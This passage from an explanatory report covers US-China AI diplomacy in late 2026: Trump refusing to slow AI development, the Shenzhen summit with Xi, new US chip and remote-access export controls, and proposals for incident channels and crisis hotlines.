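Trump ruled out the bargain at the centre of Plan A almost immediately. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He claimed a lead of at least a year, though most recent estimates suggest six to eight months. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Trump, who would have had to sign the deal, was making the same objection as Friedman. Plan A leaves the decision to his successor in 2029, who may see more evidence of danger but will face the same temptation to refuse if the United States is still ahead.

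Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The newspaper is state-owned, so its report is good evidence of what Xi wanted the public to hear, but not of how much he would concede. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting of about an hour that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

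China's foreign ministry said the two countries would draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but gave no details or dates. Analysts told bdnews24 (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026) that Trump had gained little from three summits in one year, and one thought Xi aimed to keep the talks going as long as possible. The meeting produced no limit on AI training, and it is unclear from the coverage whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place.

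But the United States tightened its chip controls around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies get much of their foreign compute through remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to bdnews24, a rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two presidents met.

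Kokotajlo expects a working deal to resemble the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union more than a treaty, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact even though neither side trusts the other. An incident channel is a very small start by comparison, closer to the gradual approach Friedman recommends, which would begin with crisis hotlines, advance notifications and limited visits to declared civilian datacentres. The two presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027.
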